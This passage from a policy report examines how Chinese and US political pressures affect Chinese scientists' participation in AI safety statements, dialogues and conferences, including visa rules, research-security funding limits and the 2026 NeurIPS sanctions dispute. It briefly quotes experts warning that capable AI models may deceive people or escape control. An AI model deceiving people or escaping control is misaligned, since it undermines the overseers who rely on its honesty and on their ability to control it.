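| Main words | "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" | "A prohibition on the development of superintelligence" |
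| Comparison or condition | Ranks the risk with pandemics and nuclear war | Keeps the ban until there is "broad scientific consensus" on safety and "strong public buy-in" |
| What must stop | Nothing | All development of superintelligence |

The extinction-risk wording looks easier for a Chinese scientist to sign because it does not ask any government or company to do anything in particular. A government that wants to lead the world in AI can make extinction risk a priority and still build more powerful models. The Center for AI Safety kept the sentence short to make it easier for people to voice concern about AI's most severe risks.

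The superintelligence wording conflicts with the right to development, at least for the most advanced systems. Requiring public support could also be awkward because it would give the public a say over a national technology programme. But the ban would apply to every country equally, and the signers want superintelligence to be controllable, which is close to the official language on human control. A Chinese scientist could also defend the ban as a restraint on American companies, which were openly racing to build such systems.

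Yao does not fit the prediction. He signed the superintelligence statement, the stronger of the two, but his name is not among the hundreds that the Center for AI Safety displayed under the milder one. He may not have been invited to sign in 2023, or he may have become more worried since. In June 2025 he warned that sufficiently intelligent models "will deceive people". A scientist with a Turing Award can take political risks that an assistant professor can't, so his choice is weak evidence of how others would weigh the two texts.

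### Why might a name be missing?

A scientist's absence from a joint statement is weak evidence of political pressure. Scientists may disagree with the text, dislike petitions or never hear of the statement. The pause letter was available in English, French, Arabic and Brazilian Portuguese, but the organisers listed no Chinese translation. That alone could have kept the number of Chinese signers down.

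The lists of signers are also incomplete and unclear in places. The IDAIS website includes Zhang Yaqin among the scientists at the Venice meeting but not in its list of Venice signers. Elsewhere IDAIS counts him as a Venice signer, which would make the mainland total 12 of 32. The Future of Life Institute's newsletter lists an AI executive called Peng Zhang among the signers of the superintelligence statement but gives no company. This could be Zhang Peng, the head of Zhipu, who signed in Beijing in 2024, but the name is common.

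Nobody from BAAI, the state-backed Beijing laboratory, signed the Shanghai statement in 2025, although three of its leaders had signed in Beijing and two in Venice. BAAI is on the US Entity List, so its leaders might have become more cautious about joining Americans. But BAAI had co-hosted the Beijing meeting, while two Shanghai institutions co-hosted the 2025 one and may have invited their own people. Zeng Yi, who had signed the first three statements, did not sign in Shanghai either. In April 2026 he warned about superintelligence on a panel with the US senator Bernie Sanders, so he was still speaking to foreigners about the subject.

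It can be hard to tell why someone signed a joint statement. Two of the Shanghai signers work for the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state think tank. They may have signed out of personal conviction, or because their employer wanted to be represented.

### Would anyone at home object?

The evidence that people in China punish or attack scholars for their foreign contacts comes from the social sciences, and none of it concerns signing an AI statement. But it helps explain why a scientist, or the office that advises them, might be cautious.

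In 2014, the Party's disciplinary body accused the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, as an institution, of foreign infiltration. A university leader who remembers the case has reason to discourage scientists from signing, even if they are willing to take the risk, because the whole university could suffer. A letter drafted by a foreign nonprofit would also be more useful to an accuser than most conversations, because nobody has to prove what it contains.

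In Zhang's study, Wang Wen warns that scholars who stray from the official line abroad may face attacks at home. This warning also applies to signing statements. Attackers usually need a recording or a translation to use a spoken remark, but an IDAIS statement comes with an official Chinese text and a list of names. They could circulate one sentence from it without the rest.

Chen Wenling's proposal that the authorities tolerate mistakes made abroad would protect signers less than speakers, because a speaker can blame a slip of the tongue or a bad translation, while a signer had time to read and consider the text. The proposal suggests that officials or employers were not tolerant enough in 2020, when Chen made it, but it doesn't show how often scholars got into trouble.

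Officials also appear to have welcomed some of the statements. *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024), an announcement by the research nonprofit FAR.AI, reports that the scientists presented the Beijing statement to senior Chinese officials, who "expressed enthusiasm". FAR.AI helped to organise the meeting, so it had a reason to describe it favourably, and officials may be polite about proposals they will never adopt. Still, the scientists were open with officials about what they had signed, and they met senior officials again in 2025, after the Shanghai statement.

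The 2025 meeting took place around the World AI Conference, a state-backed event where the government released its Global AI Governance Action Plan. AI Safety in China's *Special Edition* reports that Zheng Nanning, who had briefed the Party's Politburo on AI that April, warned at the conference that self-improving AI could escape control. A scientist was unlikely to get into trouble for signing a warning about the same danger that week, since such a senior adviser was raising it in public.

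### How does the state reward scientists for being heard?

The Chinese state wants its scholars to be heard abroad, so refusing to sign anything also has a downside. In 2016 Xi complained that China's social scientists were "unable to express ourselves and no one listens to us". According to Zhang, the government expects social scientists to strengthen China's discourse power, while it mainly wants natural scientists to bring back knowledge that helps industry. A computer scientist who signs a policy statement is therefore doing work that the state expects of social scientists.

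Chinese commentators in Zhang's study describe international conferences as a battleground of narratives. Wang Wen complains that China is too often passive and defensive in international debates. He also warns scholars about attacks at home, which is consistent with his complaint because scholars who fear their own colleagues are unlikely to speak up abroad. A 2015 government document on think tanks promised simpler rules for attending international conferences, but Chinese scholars later doubted how much had changed.

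Joint statements can serve this aim well. Foreign readers may distrust a Chinese government declaration but are more likely to listen when Yao signs a text with Bengio. The state can then point to Chinese scientists as leaders in AI safety without accepting every proposal in the text. This also benefits the scientists. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) study by Singer and colleagues describes Xue Lan, who signed three of the IDAIS statements, as an important outside adviser to the State Council. Xue, Yao and Fu Ying all have leading roles in the association that represents China abroad on AI safety. However, their influence at home may have led to the invitations to sign, rather than resulted from signing.

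Tsinghua openly celebrated the London statement. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) names Yao and Zhang Yaqin in its account of the signing, with photographs and a link to the text. The university would hardly have published this in English if it considered the signatures a political liability. But the statement was mainly about terrorists and criminals misusing AI, which officials had condemned two years earlier in the Shanghai Declaration. The announcement is therefore poor evidence of how Tsinghua would treat a young researcher who signed a call to stop Chinese companies from building superintelligence.

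## How do US visa and research-security rules add to the pressure?

A Chinese scientist who has permission from home to attend an AI forum in the United States still needs a US visa. The American hosts may also face limits on paying for the visit or working with the scientist afterwards. No general US rule bars Chinese scientists from AI meetings. The main rules cover students and visiting researchers, exports to listed organisations, and the use of federal grants. They affect meetings mostly by making visas unpredictable and hosts cautious. The strictest proposal of 2026 was still on hold in early December.

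### Whom do the visa rules cover?

*Proclamation 10043* (Trump, 2020) suspended the entry of Chinese graduate students and researchers who seek to study or do research in the US on an F (student) or J (exchange visitor) visa and have ties to an organisation that supports China's "military-civil fusion strategy". The proclamation defines this strategy as acquiring foreign technologies and diverting them to China's armed forces. A person has such ties if they now receive funding from the organisation or have ever worked, studied or done research there. Undergraduates are exempt.

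The proclamation names no organisations and leaves the Secretary of State to identify the people it covers. Boston University's *Presidential Proclamation Bans Entry to the US* relays students' reports that consular officers might be refusing them visas because of where they took their first degree. If so, an AI safety researcher could lose a place at an American laboratory because of a university they chose at 18. AAU, an association of leading research universities, and 40 other groups asked the State Department for a briefing, citing reports that officials were applying the proclamation very broadly and delaying students' careers and projects.

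People coming for a two-day conference normally use a B-1 business visa. The proclamation doesn't mention that visa, so it is more likely to stop a postdoc from spending a year in California than a professor from giving a talk there. It also exempts travel to the United Nations under the UN headquarters agreement, which should cover China's two members of the scientific panel on AI if they have to meet in New York. The proclamation may still affect forums in the long run, because researchers who never work in the United States have fewer American colleagues to invite them.

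The proclamation also required the State Department to consider revoking the visas of people already in the country, and by September 2020 the department had revoked more than 1,000. The proclamation has no expiry date, and President Biden left it in place.

In May 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced a much broader policy. In a statement reproduced in National Law Review's *State Department Issues ‘Put America First, Not China’ Visa Statement* (2025), he promised to "aggressively revoke" Chinese students' visas, and singled out students with links to the Party and those in "critical fields". He also promised closer scrutiny of all future visa applications from mainland China and Hong Kong, which would include those of professors and engineers. The next day, Boston University's *US DOS Announces Additional Vetting of Visas for Chinese Students* (2025) noted that the State Department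 had not explained what a critical field was or how it would judge applicants.

AI would likely count as a critical field. The reference to Party connections is especially awkward for deans and university presidents, many of whom sit on Party committees. Their rank helps them speak with authority at a dialogue, but it could also hurt their US visa applications.

### Where does the visa policy stand in late 2026?

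The May 2025 policy has not led to a general ban on Chinese students. President Trump later said he would welcome large numbers of them. *If China targeted our elections, why reward it with 600,000 student visas?* (2026), a Fox News opinion article, urged him to reverse that decision. But the number of student visas has fallen. *Student Visas From China and India Cut in Half Under Trump* (LaChance, 2026), a post on a conservative blog, quotes a count of 40,034 for Chinese nationals, down 34% from 61,075 in 2024. Refusals may explain part of the fall, but so may a drop in applications.

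US visa revocations have increased quickly, though not necessarily among scientists. The administration says it had revoked over 300,000 visas in Trump's second term as of 20 October, across all nationalities (CNA, *Trump administration says it has revoked over 300,000 visas*, 2026), up from about 175,000 ten weeks earlier. *US revokes over 175,000 visas since Trump's second term began* (杨, 2026) quotes the State Department saying that most of those earlier cases followed encounters with the police over offences such as assault, drunk driving and theft. The totals are therefore a poor measure of how many researchers have lost visas over security concerns.

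In July 2026 the Department of Homeland Security tried to limit foreign students to four years per stay unless they applied for an extension. Federal judge Dennis Saylor struck the rule down on 16 November, according to Chinaqw's *特朗普拟限缩国际学生与记者签证期限 联邦法官裁定驳回* (2026), a report on a Chinese news site for emigrants. Saylor called the rule arbitrary and noted it would not allow enough time for a doctorate. The government has appealed. The rule would have had little effect on conference visitors, but many of the Chinese researchers at American AI conferences are doctoral students already living in the country.

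### Delays, refusals and questions at the airport

A Chinese scientist may get a US visa too late to attend a conference. US consular officers can hold an application for further security checks, which have no fixed deadline and are more likely for applicants in sensitive technical fields. Chinese universities approve official trips for particular dates, so a visa that arrives after the meeting is useless even if the university has approved the trip.

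NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, added a second site in Mexico City in 2025, citing attendees' trouble getting visas as one reason. That trouble affected people from many countries, so the decision doesn't show how many Chinese scientists had missed earlier conferences. There is even less public evidence about how visa problems affect small AI dialogues.

The clearest cases involve policy scholars, who often attend Track II dialogues. The New York Times' *F.B.I. Bars Some China Scholars From Visiting U.S. Over Spying Fears* (2019) reported that up to 30 Chinese professors and policy experts had had their visas canceled or put under review in the previous year. One was Zhu Feng, an international relations scholar at Nanjing University, whose visa F.B.I. officers crossed out at Los Angeles airport. Officials suspected some of the scholars of links with Chinese intelligence,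 while American colleagues warned that the policy was closing a channel of communication.

A visa also does not guarantee entry. Border officers can question travellers, search their phones and laptops, and send them home. When the Associated Press reported complaints from Chinese students in 2024, the US government replied that officers turned back fewer than one in a thousand of them. Even at that rate, a senior scientist might decide that a two-day workshop is not worth the risk of being publicly refused entry or losing a personal laptop.

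### The Entity List and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence

The Entity List restricts exports to an organisation but does not stop its staff from travelling. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls for the US Commerce Department, added BAAI to the list with effect from 25 March 2025 (*Additions to the Entity List*, 2025). BAAI is the state-backed laboratory whose leaders signed several IDAIS statements. The bureau accused it of acquiring or trying to acquire American items to support China's military modernisation, and of developing large AI models and advanced chips "for defense purposes". The notice did not include the evidence.

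Anyone who wants to send BAAI any item covered by US export regulations now needs a licence, which officials will normally refuse. This includes ordinary items that other Chinese buyers can get without a licence. The regulations cover software and technology as well as physical goods, and a person can export technology by explaining it aloud.

US export rules should make little difference at an open conference, since they do not cover published information or talks that the public can attend. They also do not cover opinions about red lines for AI, which are not technology. The risk is greater in a closed technical workshop, where an American engineer might explain unpublished details of how to train or test a model to someone from BAAI. Confidentiality makes it easier for Chinese participants to speak, but it weakens the Americans' argument that the information is public.

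A cautious American university may find it simpler not to invite BAAI at all than to examine each conversation and pay for legal advice, even though the notice doesn't require it to exclude BAAI.

BAAI objected within days of being added to the Entity List, describing AI as a shared resource for humanity and asking the bureau to reverse the decision (Export Compliance Daily, *Chinese AI Academy Asks to Be Removed From Entity List*, 2025). Removal is difficult because the committee of government departments that runs the list can add an organisation by majority vote but must be unanimous to remove one. Sanctions lists can affect conferences more directly, as a dispute over NeurIPS showed in 2026.

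### What may American researchers do with federal money?

American scientists also have to report foreign ties. Marshall University's *NSF Malign Foreign Talent Recruitment Program (MFTRP) Certification Requirements* explains a rule of the National Science Foundation (NSF), a major funder of university research. Since mid-2025, researchers who lead projects under NSF awards made on or after 20 May 2024 have had to certify each year that they do not belong to a "malign" foreign recruitment programme. In these programmes, a country like China pays or rewards researchers abroad on terms that US law considers harmful, such as a requirement to transfer technology.

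The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 restricts participation in malign foreign talent recruitment programmes, but it normally exempts scholarly talks and international conferences where people openly exchange uncontrolled information. The exemption does not apply if a university on a certain Pentagon list funds or organises the event. China Daily's *Pentagon list threatens US science edge* (2026) reports that the Pentagon has extended a research-security blacklist to some of China's most prominent universities. If this is the list the Act refers to, as seems likely, an American with a federal grant now has more reason to hesitate over an invitation to speak on a Chinese campus.

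The NSF announced a stricter policy on 8 July 2026. Quaggin (2026), in *US National Science Foundation to ban projects with flagged Chinese institutions*, reports that the agency would stop weighing the risks and benefits of each collaboration and instead prohibit the use of its funds for any collaboration with organisations on US restricted lists or with their employees. These lists include the Entity List, so the ban would cover BAAI. According to SEJ's *New NSF Policy Would Ban Most Collaborations With Chinese Scientists*, which quotes a report in the journal Science, the lists name hundreds of leading Chinese institutions.

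According to the University of Kentucky's *Forthcoming NSF Research Security Policy on Collaborations with Restricted Entities*, the policy would also stop senior staff on an NSF project from holding a post at a listed institution or receiving research support from one during the award. An American professor in that role could not advise BAAI, even on AI safety. A privately funded dialogue would probably be less affected, because the ban on collaboration applies to the use of NSF money.

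The announcement did not make clear whether a conversation at a conference would count as collaboration. Guancha's *美国科研新规损人不利己，几乎要全面禁止与中国科学家合作* (2026), a Chinese account of the Science report, says that research advocates wanted the final rules to settle this, and also whether shared authorship would count on papers that researchers completed independently. The National Institutes of Health, the main US funder of medical research, already treats co-authorship as one sign of collaboration.

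The law firm Steptoe's briefing *New NSF policy on collaborations with restricted entities raises significant compliance risks* warns universities that breaching the policy could expose them to claims under the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover up to three times its losses from anyone who knowingly makes false claims for federal money. This gives a university compliance office much the same incentive to say no as a Chinese foreign-affairs office has.

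The University of Rochester's *NSF Policy Restricting Collaborations with Certain Foreign Entities* told staff to prepare for the NSF's ban on listed institutions, which the agency intended to bring in on 1 October 2026. AIBS's *Ask Congress to Extend the Block on the Proposed OMB Grants Rule*, an appeal by an association of biologists, reports that the NSF later dropped some provisions from its draft funding rules. Those provisions rested solely on a separate White House proposal, so their removal does not mean the NSF has abandoned the ban.

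### The White House proposal and the bills in Congress

On 29 May 2026 the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) proposed new conditions for grants from all federal agencies that would go much further than the NSF policy. The proposal would ban the use of federal funds for any "bilateral or multilateral collaboration, agreement, program, or activity" with covered foreign countries or entities, according to Inside Government Contracts' *Proposed rule would fundamentally impact federal grant and financial assistance framework* (2026). China is the most prominent of these countries, according to Guancha.

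The word "multilateral" matters for AI forums. Since 2011 the Wolf Amendment has barred NASA from using its funds for bilateral work with China. In 2013 a NASA centre turned away Chinese scientists from a conference on planets outside the solar system. Some American astronomers announced a boycott, and Frank Wolf, the congressman behind the law, pointed out that it did not cover multilateral meetings. NASA then reversed the decision. Under OMB's wording, a federally funded meeting might no longer be exempt even if it is multilateral.

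The proposal would also make it harder to charge any conference to a federal grant, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026). Global Times' *Proposed US rule barring China science collaboration sparks outcry from US scientists* (2026) cites a Washington Post report that the proposal had drawn nearly half a million public comments. The Post analysed 50,000 of them and found about 88% were negative, though many commenters may have objected to other parts of the rule, such as the power it gives political appointees over grants.

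A temporary spending law that Trump signed on 2 September bars OMB from finishing the rule until 11 December 2026. Nonprofit Brief's *The Grant Rule Freeze Is Now Law* (2026) gives the votes as 90 to 6 in the Senate and 370 to 48 in the House. These large majorities are weak evidence of support for working with China, since the law also kept the government open.

Some members of Congress want to permanently ban anyone with a federal research award from using the money to collaborate with organisations on the restricted lists. John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, introduced a bill to do this, the *Securing Innovation and Research from Adversaries Act* (2026), on 19 May. It will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it first. IANS's *Chinese access to US labs draws Senate scrutiny* (2026) reports that two Republican senators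 urged the government to curb Chinese nationals' access to America's national laboratories, which would affect visitors as well as employees.

American academics face travel checks too. White House guidelines from July 2024 require universities with more than $50 million a year in federal research funding to run a security programme that covers foreign travel. In November 2024 the governor of Texas banned state employees from travelling to China for work. A computer scientist at a public university in Texas could not go to a Shanghai forum on university business, even if the Chinese participants had permission to attend.

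The table shows how the main measures would affect a short AI meeting in the United States.

| Measure | Whom it binds | Likely effect on the meeting | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proclamation 10043 | Chinese graduate students and researchers on F or J visas | Little on a short visit, but it can block a longer research stay | In force |
| May 2025 visa policy | Chinese students, with closer checks on all Chinese applicants | Makes any visa less predictable | No general ban on students |
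| Entity List | Anyone exporting to a listed organisation | Its staff may attend, but sharing unpublished technology may need a licence | In force |
| NSF ban | Researchers with NSF awards | May keep staff of listed institutions out of NSF-funded workshops | NSF planned to start it on 1 October |
| OMB rule | All recipients of federal grants | Could rule out federal money for meetings with Chinese institutions | Blocked until 11 December |

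### The China Initiative

Many scientists' fears go back to the China Initiative, which the US Justice Department ran from November 2018 to February 2022. Its stated aims were to prosecute economic espionage and trade-secret theft, and to find researchers who were passing technology to China. Prosecutors also charged academics with hiding Chinese funding or posts from US agencies, even without accusing them of spying.

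Several of these cases failed. A judge acquitted Anming Hu, a nanotechnology researcher at the University of Tennessee, in September 2021 after a jury failed to reach a verdict. Prosecutors dropped their case against Gang Chen, a mechanical engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), in January 2022. They did win a conviction against the Harvard chemist Charles Lieber, who is not of Chinese descent, for lying about his ties to a Chinese university and recruitment programme.

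MIT Technology Review (2021) built a database of 77 cases under the US Justice Department's China Initiative and found that nearly 90% of the defendants were of Chinese heritage. About a quarter of the defendants had been convicted by then, though many cases were still open. When the department ended the initiative, Matthew Olsen, its head of national security, said he had found no evidence of bias in the prosecutions. He acknowledged that the initiative's name had helped create a harmful impression that the department treated people with ties to China differently.

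*Caught in the crossfire* (Xie et al., 2023) surveyed 1,304 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities between December 2021 and March 2022. Of these, 72% did not feel safe as academic researchers, 42% were afraid to conduct research, and about 61% had thought of leaving the United States. Among those who had received federal grants, 45% now avoided applying for them. The survey was not a random sample, and worried scientists may have been more likely to respond, so the percentages could be too high.

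The scientists surveyed live and work in the United States, and many are American citizens, so the survey does not show how scientists based in China feel about visiting. It does help explain why a guest from China might have trouble finding a host, since colleagues of Chinese descent often know the guest best and may feel most exposed if they send an invitation.

Seth reported in *‘China Initiative 2.0’* (June 2026) that immigration lawyers and activists claimed the Trump administration was again targeting Chinese researchers in the United States more heavily.

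### Does the security case justify the cost?

The US government argues that China uses open research to strengthen its armed forces. Proclamation 10043 says that Chinese authorities use some students, mostly postgraduates and postdoctoral researchers, as "non-traditional collectors" of intellectual property. In a statement that Quaggin quotes, Moolenaar defended the NSF policy by arguing that federal money should not pay for work with Chinese organisations that threaten national security or abuse human rights.

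People have stolen research for China. Razdan (2026) reports in *‘Lack of moral character’* that Yu Zhou and Li Chen, a couple convicted of stealing trade secrets for China, had lost their US citizenship. They had worked in laboratories at a children's hospital in Ohio and had taken secrets about medical research. In January 2026, a San Francisco jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing files on the company's AI supercomputers to benefit China.

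All three worked inside the institutions they stole from and had access for years. Their cases are evidence for carefully controlling access to laboratories and company networks, but they provide little evidence about the danger of a visitor who attends a forum for two days. Such a visitor could still collect useful information or recruit an insider.

Critics say the broad rules harm the United States more than they protect it. According to Guancha, Stanford physicist Peter Michelson says the NSF policy and OMB proposal would only harm American science. *The impact of US-China tensions on US science* (Ruixue Jia and colleagues, 2024) offers evidence from medical research, where the National Institutes of Health began investigating undisclosed foreign ties in 2018. After the investigations began, scientists who had worked with colleagues in China became less productive than similar scientists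 who had worked with people in other countries. The study does not cover AI safety, but it suggests that investigations can harm the work of many more people than are accused.

### How do the two systems reinforce each other?

US measures make Chinese officials' warnings about travel more believable. In early 2025, officials advised AI executives to avoid the United States, partly because they worried that US authorities might detain the executives. An executive who had read about the China Initiative would find this plausible, even though its academic cases mostly involved people working in the United States. Officials who refuse a trip can also cite visas cancelled at the airport as a reason, without mentioning politics.

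Chinese state media report the US measures prominently and often quote American critics. Science and Technology Daily's *NSF's China-related Entity Ban Severely Undermines China-US Sci-Tech Cooperation* (2026) predicted a "Chilling Effect" on American academics. China Daily's *Proposed US rule triggers fears of research decoupling* (2026) repeated a warning of "near-complete decoupling". Scientists in China who read this coverage may reasonably conclude that Americans no longer want to work with them, although many of the Americans quoted were trying to stop the rules.

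Chinese controls give Washington reasons for suspicion. The permission and trip reports that Chinese universities require are mostly routine paperwork, and historians and chemists have to complete them too. But an American security officer may think a visitor who attends with official permission and reports back closely resembles the "non-traditional collector" in the proclamation. The reported debriefings of AI executives are harder to dismiss as routine.

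Chinese retaliation could make matters worse. *China hints at retaliation after US tightens student and journalist visa rules* (Chen, 2026) reports that Beijing hinted at countermeasures to the July 2026 visa rule. If Beijing restricted American academics, it would be harder for them to attend forums in China, where some of the most productive AI dialogues have taken place.

Each government has its own reasons to control scientists, independent of the other's rules. Chinese universities required approval for foreign travel long before Proclamation 10043, and the reported advice to avoid the United States came a month before the BAAI listing and three months before Rubio's announcement. Americans have worried about stolen technology for decades. The interaction between the two countries' rules probably matters most in individual decisions. When a Chinese administrator and an American compliance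 officer are both unsure about a harmless workshop, each can cite the other country's rules as a reason to say no.

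## What did the 2026 NeurIPS dispute show about pressure from both sides?

In March 2026 Chinese AI researchers came under pressure from both the US and China over NeurIPS, a leading AI research conference. Its organisers published a rule that seemed to ban papers from Huawei and dozens of other Chinese organisations because of US sanctions. Chinese scientific societies called for a boycott. The organisers apologised and narrowed the rule within days, but the China Association for Science and Technology (CAST), a state-affiliated federation of scientific societies, did not withdraw the penalties it had announced. Researchers whom the narrowed rule allowed to submit papers could therefore still be penalised in China for taking part.

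A foundation in San Diego runs the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS). According to NeurIPS (2025), the 2025 conference received 21,575 papers and accepted 5,290. Praas, Spanz and colleagues (2025) analysed the affiliations on all the accepted papers and found that Chinese and US institutions accounted for a substantial share. The news magazine The Wire China, citing the same project's analysis, reports that China had overtaken the United States in papers presented and Tsinghua had replaced Google as the top contributor.

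### Five days in March

The foundation released its 2026 conference handbook on 23 March. It said it could not provide "services", including peer review and publication, to people representing sanctioned organisations, according to *Top AI Conference Tightens Sanctions Compliance, Snaring Chinese Tech Giants* (2026) by Caixin, a Chinese business news outlet. Caixin noted that NeurIPS had never before explicitly tied submissions to US sanctions. The handbook linked to a US government search tool that included many well-known Chinese technology companies.

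On Wednesday the China Computer Federation (CCF), the country's main society for computer scientists, called on everyone in the field in China to stop submitting papers to NeurIPS and to refuse to review for it or provide any other academic services. The state newspaper Guangming Daily reproduced the appeal. The CCF also threatened to remove NeurIPS from its catalogue of recommended conferences if the organisers did not promptly correct their mistake.

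The China Association for Science and Technology (CAST) joined in on Thursday, accusing the organisers of bringing "political hegemony into academic exchanges" (Tang, 2026, *China Science Body Condemns NeurIPS Over Alleged Politicization*). On Friday 27 March, it announced in its *Statement* (2026) that it would accept no more applications for funding to attend NeurIPS 2026 and would not count the conference's papers as "representative achievements" when researchers applied for CAST-funded projects.

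NeurIPS apologised on X the same day, soon after CAST's announcement, according to the Reuters reporter Eduardo Baptista. On its website, NeurIPS (2026) blamed a miscommunication between the foundation and its lawyers and said it had never meant to go beyond what the law required.

The timing suggests that the Chinese protests had an effect. Wang Feiyue, a senior figure in the Chinese Association of Automation, asked in the Chinese edition of Global Times whether NeurIPS would have changed course without them. But researchers outside China were protesting too, and a lawyer who rechecked the link would have found the mistake anyway. NeurIPS had reason to fear a boycott because it had used almost 22,000 technical reviewers the year before and Chinese institutions were among its biggest contributors.

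### Which US list did the handbook mean?

The US Treasury's SDN List names "Specially Designated Nationals and Blocked Persons", with whom Americans may not do business. NeurIPS's *Institutional Eligibility* page, which contains the corrected rule, treats peer review, editing and publishing as services that may not be provided to anyone on that list. The handbook had linked to a search tool of the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), which also covers people and companies under narrower restrictions, when it should have linked only to the SDN List.

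For Chinese technology companies, the most important of those restrictions is a ban on investment. It bars Americans from buying shares in certain companies that the Treasury associates with China's military or surveillance industries, but not from reviewing a paper by an engineer at one of those companies. Anyone who assumed that every result in the search tool meant a ban on services would have been wrong about these companies.

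The Entity List, which restricts exports, is separate, and OFAC's tool does not search it. But the handbook also referred to "trade restrictions", so a researcher at a university on the Entity List might well have thought the rule applied to them.

| US list | Chinese examples | First version of the handbook | Corrected rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| SDN List | Integrity Technology Group, a Beijing cybersecurity company | No submissions | No submissions |
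| Treasury's investment ban | Huawei, SMIC, SenseTime, Megvii | Seemed to bar submissions | Submissions allowed |
| Entity List | BAAI, Beihang University, Harbin Institute of Technology | Unclear from the wording | Submissions allowed |

The table applies only to organisations that are not also on the SDN List. The corrected rule also excludes anyone NeurIPS "reasonably believes" to represent or be affiliated with a listed organisation, so a researcher can be ineligible without being listed personally.

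Press reports often mixed up the lists. Yicai (2026), a Chinese financial news service, said NeurIPS had excluded institutions on the "entity list". An AI-generated summary on Caixin's page described Huawei and SenseTime as being on the SDN List. Even the corrected NeurIPS page wrongly places OFAC in the State Department.

The figures for how many institutions the rule affected are also unreliable. Tang writes that the SDN List includes about 873 Chinese entities, and Wang says that NeurIPS banned more than 800, but neither explains the count. If Tang's figure is right, it covers organisations that NeurIPS still excludes, not those affected only by the mistake. The Wire China describes the SDN List as targeting drug traffickers and terrorist groups, which rarely submit machine learning papers. It says the wider database includes dozens of Chinese entities, which is probably closer to the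 number the mistake could have excluded.

It is also debatable whether the law requires NeurIPS to reject every paper from an organisation on the SDN List. The Transmitter's *Neuroscience conference policy draws confusion, apology* reports that in 2004 OFAC reversed a ruling that would have made journals seek permission to edit papers from countries under US embargoes. That decision concerned countries, not listed organisations, so it doesn't settle the question. Yasser Roudi of King's College London told The Transmitter that NeurIPS could at least have said whether it had asked OFAC for an exemption.

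Roudi and the American neuroscientist Anthony Zador both favoured moving conferences out of the United States. With the 2026 meeting in Sydney, most participants do not need a US visa, but NeurIPS is still subject to US sanctions law because its foundation is American.

### What would taking part cost a Chinese researcher?

CAST's measures were narrower than some reports suggested. *China tech groups call for boycott of top AI conference* (2026), an article from the news agency AFP published in The Star, says that CAST would no longer recognise papers accepted by NeurIPS in 2026. CAST's statement applies only to its own projects, and adds that CAST will still recognise a paper's academic influence if the relevant Chinese society evaluates it fairly. CAST did not tell universities to ignore the papers when hiring or promoting staff, and a researcher with other funding could still travel to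 Sydney.

The CCF's threat could have done more damage. Many Chinese universities use its catalogue to judge publications, so removing NeurIPS could have made a paper there count for less, even for a doctoral student who had never applied to CAST. Wang, who wants China to rely less on foreign conferences, acknowledges that papers at leading Western venues were for a time important in promotions and project reviews.

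Researchers had little time to decide. Full papers for NeurIPS 2026 were due by 6 May, according to a list of deadlines on a Shanghai Jiao Tong University academic's website. The deadlines for ICML and ACL, two other leading AI conferences, had passed in January. A student with a paper ready in April could submit it to NeurIPS and risk disapproval at home, or wait for another conference while competitors published similar work.

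Co-authors made it harder to choose whether to submit. The first version of the handbook seemed to also exclude collaborators of sanctioned organisations, so a Tsinghua student could have lost a publication because one co-author worked at Huawei. The correction removed that problem, but co-authors could still disagree about a boycott. One researcher at a Chinese university told The Wire China that it was a "rather difficult decision", partly because his co-authors worked in different regions, institutions and companies and had different priorities. An American co-author would lose nothing in China by submitting, and might resent having to wait.

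### Did people refuse out of conviction or under pressure?

Some people clearly refused to work for NeurIPS because they objected to the rule. Tan Zhi Xuan, a computer scientist at the National University of Singapore, announced on 26 March that she would not review papers that year. She was not a member of a listed institution or a citizen of a sanctioned country, and nothing suggests that a Chinese body could have penalised her. The next day she welcomed the correction but said she still disliked "unilateral U.S. control" over academic publishing.

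Caixin's AI-generated summary names three others who refused, two researchers at the Chinese technology company Tencent who declined senior roles and Nan Jiang of the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, who declined to review for the first time since 2020. The summary is wrong about the SDN List, so it is weak evidence for these refusals too. If it is accurate here, Jiang's case resembles Tan's, since an academic in Illinois does not depend on the CCF for promotion. The Tencent researchers may have felt just as strongly, but they worked for a Chinese company while Chinese scientific bodies were calling for a boycott. If they were refusing under pressure, they could hardly have said so in public.

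The evidence of pressure on authors is better, although second-hand. A Chinese scientist who had previously helped to manage reviewing for NeurIPS told The Wire China that many peers had decided not to submit. They feared that others in China would consider submitting "politically incorrect" and that this would harm their careers. The scientist spoke after the apology, when NeurIPS was again accepting papers from Huawei, so the original ban could no longer explain the peers' decision. Those peers may still have distrusted the organisers, and one person's impression is not enough to establish how many stayed away.

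Researchers could also agree with the criticism and still take part. Lijun Wu, a Chinese scientist on the 2026 organising committee, wrote on the social network Xiaohongshu that "we cannot always tie our destiny to rules formulated by others." The NeurIPS website still lists organisers from Peking University and the Chinese company Ant Group. A count of refusals alone would miss people like Wu, who shared much of the anger but apparently stayed.

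Public statements rarely show whether a researcher acted from conviction or under pressure, because someone who refuses on principle and someone who fears for their job can both cite academic freedom. Private messages from before the CCF's appeal would be better evidence, but none seem to be public.

### The 2019 dispute over Huawei reviewers

A similar dispute arose in May 2019, after the Commerce Department put Huawei on the Entity List. The IEEE, an American engineering society that publishes many journals, stopped Huawei employees from reviewing papers because it worried that showing them unpublished research might count as an export. Huawei's engineers could still submit their own papers, whereas in 2026 NeurIPS appeared to refuse papers from Huawei altogether.

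The IEEE lifted its restriction within days, after the Commerce Department clarified the rules. AFP attributes the reversal to strong opposition from Chinese academics. As with NeurIPS, both explanations may be true, since the protests gave the IEEE a reason to seek clarification quickly. In both cases, an American organisation with no obvious wish to exclude Chinese scientists first applied the law too broadly. A computer science professor at an American public university described this habit to The Wire China: "Everyone tends to overreact in order to be on the safe side."

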